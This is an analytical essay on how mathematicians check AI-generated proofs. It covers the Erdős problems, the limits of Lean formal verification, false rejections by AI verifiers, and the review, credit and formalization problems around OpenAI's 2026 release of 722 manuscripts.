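The four results are modest. One follows directly from known theorems. Two answer only part of a problem, and in both cases Aletheia also attempted another part and got it wrong. The fourth, for Erdős-1051, shows that a certain infinite sum is always irrational when the whole numbers in it grow fast enough. Feng and colleagues say that none of the four would make a research paper alone, but they rate this one as slightly non-trivial, and the team later extended it into a paper with more help from AI.

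### Erdős-75 and the limits of formal proof

Since prose proofs take so much reading, an obvious remedy is to require formal ones. Erdős-75 shows how much work would remain.

The problem concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour its points so that no two joined points share a colour. Erdős asked whether a graph could need uncountably many colours even though every large finite piece of it contains many points with no lines between them. Aletheia correctly answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. Another of Google's internal models answered a stronger version of the question.

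The team then learned from outside experts that Erdős had intended a different problem from the one listed. He had also wanted the graph itself to have only ℵ₁ points, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity, and the second model's graph has more. The website had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out this condition. He had included it in two other papers.

Lean would have accepted a valid formal proof of the listed version. A careful reader comparing the code with the website, or the website with the 1995 paper, would have found no mismatch. Only someone who knew the subject or had read the other papers could have caught the error. Lean also would not have shown that one of those papers, from 1982, already contained essentially the same argument as the second model's.

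Formal checking in Lean would still have caught an invalid step in the second model's argument, which the team repaired by adding an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets. It would also have spared people from grading the 137 flawed answers, which were most of the answers they graded.

But requiring formal proofs also produces false rejections. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean because the argument relies on standard results that Lean's library lacks. (Bloom also runs the website.) A claim's chance of being accepted then depends on how much of its field other people have already written in Lean, so a strange claim in a well-covered field may be more likely to pass than an ordinary one elsewhere.

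In May 2026, a second Google DeepMind team ran an agent on 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had already formalized in Lean, and announced that it had resolved nine. All nine proofs passed the checker. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and that the proofs unambiguously resolved only four. Whether the agent resolved one of the others depends on which of several meanings of "density" Erdős intended. For another, it proved a variant and left the main problem open.

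Adamczewski and Bloom's own test settles what each problem means before any model attempts it. Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, chose the reading closest to the spirit of each ambiguous one, and reviewed the new Lean statements himself. Experts then do this work once per problem rather than once per answer, which saves a great deal of their time if machines produce thousands of answers.

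It also removes one way a screen could penalise a surprising result. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of graph, almost two-colourable but needing infinitely many colours, always exists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved them wrong with an elementary argument. As unsolicited prose, the argument might well have looked like another misreading, but the checker accepted it because the statement was already fixed. This approach suits lists of known questions but can't help with claims that answer new ones.

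### The answers nobody examined

Aletheia's verifier approved no answer for 488 of the 700 problems, and people didn't examine the agent's work on those. For many of them, the agent may never have had a plausible argument, while for others it may have drafted and discarded several. The agent returns nothing when it fails, which is useful to mathematicians with little time, but nobody knows how often it discarded something correct.

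The study's results fit a verifier that rejected one in five correct answers as well as one that rejected half. About three answers as good as the 13 would have been lost among the 488 in the first case, and about 13 in the second.

The quick human grading is a little less opaque, because people at least looked at the 185 answers it removed. However, Feng and colleagues don't report having specialists reread a sample. The only evidence of the graders' reliability is a footnote about Erdős-1051, the best of the four new results. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer. Four accepted it with minor corrections and one marked it wrong. They disagreed over a single deduction, which Aletheia had justified by "standard comparison theorems", and debating it didn't resolve the disagreement. If one of the five, picked at random, had graded the answer alone, the answer would have had a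 one in five chance of failing. For the paper, the team replaced that answer with the output of another run.

As far as the footnote shows, the dissenting mathematician thought the step was too loosely argued, not that it was false. That objection is relevant to unfamiliar work in general. A proof can skip steps that its readers recognise as routine, but a proof in an unfamiliar style has fewer of them. It therefore needs more detail before readers trust it as much, and a hurried grader may stop at any of the added details.

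All 13 successful answers use known methods or known results. This could be because the agent produced no other kind of argument, or because the verifier, which runs on the same model that writes the solutions, approved only familiar ones. The first explanation seems more likely for a model from late 2025, but there is no way to check without the rejected drafts.

Examining all 488 would have required roughly 1,000 to 1,500 referee reports, judging by the First Proof project, which tests AI on mathematicians' unpublished research problems. Its second round used thirty referees to assess 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. A random sample of 40 would need only about as many reports as that round, and would show whether the verifier was filtering out many correct answers, but not whether it was filtering out a few.

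### Using later solutions to check earlier rejections

Mathematics offers a quicker check, because other people keep working on the same problems. By the time Feng and colleagues published, AI systems run by others had produced new solutions to six problems on which the paper reports no success by Aletheia: Erdős-205, 281, 401, 543, 728 and 729. Each solution is a reason to go back to Aletheia's logs, because someone who knows a correct solution can usually judge an old draft much faster than someone who doesn't.

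To estimate how often the verifier rejects correct answers, a team would check the agent's drafts for every problem solved since, count the correct ones that the verifier rejected, and divide by all the correct ones that the agent wrote. As an invented example, suppose that people have since solved 100 of the 488 problems and that the logs hold correct drafts for ten of them. The verifier approved 13 correct answers, so its rate of false rejection on solved problems would be 10 out of 23, or 43%. The other 90 problems would not count toward the rate, because the agent wrote no correct drafts for them. The same search through the 185 answers that people discarded would test the quick grading.

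The later solution alone proves nothing about the earlier rejection, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra several attempts at some problems, it solved Erdős-548 and Erdős-571 in one of three attempts each, and Erdős-1 in two of four. Aletheia may have failed by chance, or the later systems may have been stronger or better prompted.

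An old draft can be correct even if it doesn't match the published solution, because a problem can have different proofs. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that Astra's four proofs of Erdős-126 used three distinct arguments. A grader who checked Aletheia's drafts only for resemblance to the published solution would repeat the mistake the audit is supposed to detect, so a draft that uses a different argument still needs a full reading.

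The solved problems are also a biased sample, because those solved soon afterwards, especially by similar models, probably have accessible solutions. A false-rejection rate measured on them could underestimate the rate for harder problems, and greatly underestimate it for correct drafts built on an idea that later solvers haven't had either.

### The Erdős problems since January 2026

Thirteen of 700 is 1.9%, and four of 700 is 0.6%. Neither figure is a good guide to what AI can do now. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a retrospective from November, says that January's solutions were generally regarded as low-hanging fruit, and Feng and colleagues described them in much the same way.

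Mathematicians and hobbyists had formed a small community on the website after Bloom added a comments section in August 2025. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" between October and February, mostly by searching the literature. Much of the early work came from outsiders using public chatbots. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left university, fed batches of problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto announced a solution to Erdős-333 that he believed was the first fully autonomous one. Within hours another user pointed to the 1977 paper. By 4 January the pair had solved Erdős-728, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

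Price checks an answer by giving it to a fresh copy of the chatbot and repeating until it seems sound, which is Aletheia's cycle done by hand. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to judge the results, so he relies on Barreto to find mathematicians who will. Price and Barreto have good contacts and can get their claims read, but many others can't. Bloom says the site now attracts papers of 100 to 200 pages, written and checked by an AI, that "no human is going to read".

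The important results of 2026 were received differently. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so the disproof was unprecedented as well as correct. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper, and others soon improved the result. It got that attention because the problem was famous and OpenAI had chosen to present this one claim. The case shows that experts will accept a surprising result from a machine once they examine it, but it is little evidence of how they would treat such a result if it were one of 212 answers awaiting a quick grade.

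Progress on the hardest problems has been quick since then. In the September benchmark of 68 conjectures, GPT-6 Astra solved two on a budget of $300 per problem, and the four other models solved none. Extra attempts brought Astra's total to five. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them through a single release by OpenAI. Bloom had chosen all 68 because a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. None of Aletheia's four new answers met that standard.

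The supply of expert attention hasn't grown to match. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve them because he sees no point now that AI can do it. In November 2025, Terence Tao was still replying in the comments to van Doorn's arguments on the day van Doorn posted them. He has since stepped away from the site to get his own work done.

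## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on the code-sharing site GitHub. The manuscripts reported solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups. It said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about 9% of them led to something it thought worth publishing. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

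According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. It says it has settled special cases of another 27%. The 6% isn't strictly comparable with Aletheia's 1.9% on the Erdős problems because the two sets of problems differ too much, but many of OpenAI's were much harder.

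### Corrections in the first two days

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. It also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and replacing an obsolete citation. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there were more errors to find.

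The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, which is a lower limit on the share with faults. Nobody has published how many manuscripts specialists had closely read by then. If they had read a tenth, the 17 would be almost a quarter of those.

OpenAI had warned readers about the manuscripts without formal proofs, writing in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). The three withdrawn manuscripts had no formal proof, but this is weak evidence that formal proof prevented errors elsewhere. More than half of the manuscripts had none, so a single mistake occurring at random would probably have been among them anyway.

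None of these early changes withdrew a result because someone had already proved it. The literature search for the Erdős answers took a long time, which suggests that two days was too short to expect such a withdrawal.

### Sorting by formal proof

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years, explains how to read such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company released the papers while some of the formalizations were incomplete.

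One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think Lean had checked a proof of the whole conjecture.

That leaves about 250 theorems whose code at least appears to state the main result. Someone still has to confirm that it states the result correctly. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do no harm, since Lean could never accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that weakens the statement is more dangerous, because it can turn a hard theorem into an easy one whose proof Lean will accept.

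Comparing the statements can take a long time. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, still lacks many definitions, so anyone writing a statement that uses them has to write the definitions too. One proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Claims that need new concepts will tend to have longer statements, so experts will need more time to check them even though Lean has checked the proofs.

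The reader also has to compile the code, or find someone who can. Buzzard ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Most code is far smaller.

On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that people had still not systematically run the tests he recommends. He has no reason to expect failures and sees no obstacle to running the tests.

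Lean can also contain errors. In August 2026, its developers had to fix bugs in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. AI agents are very good at finding such bugs, as Lean's creator explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command rechecks a proof with all of them. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of the new kernels and a proof of its consistency, under close human supervision. A false proof would now have to pass checks by several separately written programs, so a misstated theorem is probably the greater worry.

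### Field, fame and the laboratory's own judgment

More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code to sort by. Fortnow, a complexity theorist, sorted by field instead. He picked out 103 groups containing 188 papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics, logic and related subjects, and marked those with a formal proof. Sorting by field directs a claim to someone who can judge it, whether or not the claim is surprising. It reduces the number of papers for any one reader by about three-quarters, but that is still far more than a person can read closely.

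Readers can narrow the set of manuscripts further by starting with the famous problems. Leech and colleagues count 90 apparent proofs of problems from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. They judge at least three of the results to be worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Because a problem's fame doesn't depend on its answer, starting with famous problems doesn't penalize surprising answers. Readers who do this are most likely to miss an unusual and useful method in the solution to an obscure problem.

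OpenAI gave the model a list of known problems, so every result answers a question that somebody had already asked. The release can therefore show how readers treat surprising answers, but not how they would treat a strange new question from a machine.

Readers short of time could also begin with the 78 counterexamples. A counterexample often takes less time to check than a general proof, because the reader can examine a single object. It may also contradict what specialists expected, so this quick way of sorting could favour unprecedented claims.

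OpenAI has information that would help readers choose among the results, such as how often repeated attempts reached the same answer. A laboratory could publish its confidence in each result before anyone checks it, and outsiders could later compare those estimates with the errors they found. If the results it rated at 95% held up about 95% of the time, its next ranking would deserve some trust. Without such a record, readers can't easily tell whether it chose its highlights on merit or for publicity.

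### What the mathematicians' advisory group asked for

A week before the release, the independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) published guidance on how to carry it out. The group, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they decided, with its agreement, to form a separate group. AGMAI says its members are not paid for the work.

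AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would involve and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), it first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. It wrote the other recommendations on the assumption that laboratories will continue. The table compares some of its requests with OpenAI's release.

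| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| The name of the model | An unnamed "internal frontier model" |
| Prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Ten summaries of reasoning |
| Time and estimated cost for every result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Lean code for about 45% of manuscripts |
| A scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository |
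| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the laboratory chose them | Statistics on the number of problems attempted |

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on the group's advice and is exploring repositories hosted by the mathematical community. arXiv would have been a slow alternative because it caps submissions at two a month. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only the ten proofs that had summaries. They estimate the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

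AGMAI also asked laboratories to search the literature for related ideas, cite them, and have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper. A machine can do this work quickly, and readers would otherwise have to do it themselves. AGMAI also wants laboratories to pay for the work of understanding the results, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding who gets the money. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

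#### Why the failed attempts matter

The number of failures affects how far a reader should trust the successes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the problems it can't solve. If 4,000 attempts produce 372 results, about 74 of those results, or 20%, are wrong. If the model needed only 827 attempts to produce 372 results, which is the 45% success rate that Leech and colleagues quote from an earlier OpenAI announcement, only about nine, or 2.5%, would be wrong, though the two sets of papers could look equally good.

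This calculation matters only for manuscripts without a valid formal proof of the right statement. For those, the reader has only the prose and a sense of how often the model is wrong.

A list of the failures would be more useful than the total. If the model had failed on nearly every problem in one branch of geometry, readers would have reason to be careful with its one claimed success there. The failures also add to the cost of each result. The model made almost 11 attempts for each of the 372 results, so if failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each result cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000 on the estimate above, which would still be cheap for an open problem.

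OpenAI may also have discarded correct proofs. The repository contains results on 372 problems, and outsiders can't search the model's work on the other 3,600 or so for correct arguments that the model or its operators rejected. Comparing that work with later solutions could help to find them, as it could with Aletheia's rejected drafts, but only OpenAI could do this.

### Where groups of experts looked

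Experts gave far more attention to two other results that OpenAI announced in 2026. In May, nine mathematicians wrote the companion paper on its disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. One of them, Thomas Bloom, keeps the list of Erdős problems. His support carried some weight because, as Mentat's *The redemption proof* recalls, he had pointed out seven months earlier that ten Erdős problems OpenAI claimed to have solved already had published solutions.

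Later in October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

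By early December there was little public sign of a similar panel for any of the 722 manuscripts. More than three dozen mathematicians talked to The Verge about the release, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), but they mostly reacted to its size. The First Proof project used two or three referees for each submission. At that rate, refereeing one manuscript from each of the 372 groups would take about 740 to 1,120 reports. Giving every group a panel of five would create 1,860 places, and many of the same specialists would have to fill them.

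Readers of the 722 manuscripts also couldn't question the model that wrote them, because OpenAI hadn't released it. They could ask a public model to explain a step, but that model might misread the argument in the same places they did.

#### The August proofs and missing credit

OpenAI had released a much smaller set on 1 August, with ten results in geometry, coding theory, group theory and other subjects. People used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized every argument in Lean. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the computing used to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at its public prices.

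These ten results had the best logical checking of any large AI release up to then. But *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reported that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments in the proofs, without citations. Lean doesn't check who thought of an argument first. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* says that reading the formal statement is the only human step left, but crediting earlier work is another.

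Missing citations also make triage harder. If a paper cites a known theorem for its third step, a specialist can go straight to the new steps. The citation also identifies someone who could probably check the paper faster than anyone else. Without the citation, the proof may look more original than it is, and that person may never hear about it.

### Surprising theorems that Lean has accepted

Unfamiliar claims are at no disadvantage when Lean formally checks their correctness, because it applies the same rules whether or not experts expected the conclusion. A wrong claim can pass only if the theorem is misstated or the checker has a bug.

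Experts still have good reason to be more suspicious of a surprising theorem until they have read its formal statement. Suppose 5% of Lean statements contain a slip that makes the theorem easier, and the model can prove half of these easier versions. Suppose also that experts would have given a familiar theorem, stated correctly, a 50% chance of having a proof the model could find. Once Lean accepts a proof, the chance that the statement contains a slip is 5%. For a surprising theorem that experts would have given only a 2% chance, it is 57%. Carefully comparing the formal statement with the intended theorem removes this difference, so the checks that Buzzard describes are most valuable for the claims that experts find hardest to believe.

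The OpenAI release contains at least one such claim, a method for multiplying whole numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the number of digits. Computer scientists had widely believed that n log n was the limit. David Harvey, one of the two people who first achieved n log n, wrote a note on the new algorithm the same month. The surprising result seems to have attracted an expert, though the problem was famous and one of the people best able to judge it was easy to identify.

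The penalty may return when readers choose among results that are all correct. In the worked illustration, experts read 501 claims at a pass mark of 2, and only 3.3 of them were correct and unprecedented. If formal checking first removed every wrong claim, and the experts then read the 501 highest-scoring of the 1,000 that remained, they would read about 8.5 unprecedented claims. Drawing 501 at random would give them 25. The scores are no longer needed to keep out wrong claims after the formal check, so ranking by score only pushes the unprecedented claims down the list.

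Readers may choose differently. Someone who already knows the theorems are correct can pick the strangest one without risking a week on a mistake. The evidence so far doesn't show whether mathematicians do this, because nobody has recorded which of the 722 manuscripts people have read.

Terence Tao has warned that a correct proof is worth less than it seems if nobody learns from it. In September he and 24 other Fields medallists signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, and that companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as a benchmark. By that standard, Lean doesn't relieve an overload of proofs, because mathematicians still have to read them to understand them. Tao has also been more hopeful. Willison (2026) quotes a June *IEEE Spectrum* article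 about Tao's vision of "big mathematics", large collaborations where people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work.

Other mathematicians expect AI to help with the checking. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) writes that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can now formally verify their own papers, and he links to instructions. If readers can do the same for other people's papers, they won't have to wait for OpenAI, which has promised to add more formal proofs, to verify the manuscripts that lack them. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), seven specialists in formalization, share some of this optimism in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, but they warn that formalizing everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage.

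Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in late October also proposed a way to encourage people to read AI proofs. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments give credit in hiring and promotion for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics, and place less value on being the first to prove a result. This credit could give people a reason to adopt a machine's claim and explain it to others, which they usually lack. But the recommendation refers to proofs of "a significant result", so young mathematicians seeking credit would still have good reason to start with the famous problems.
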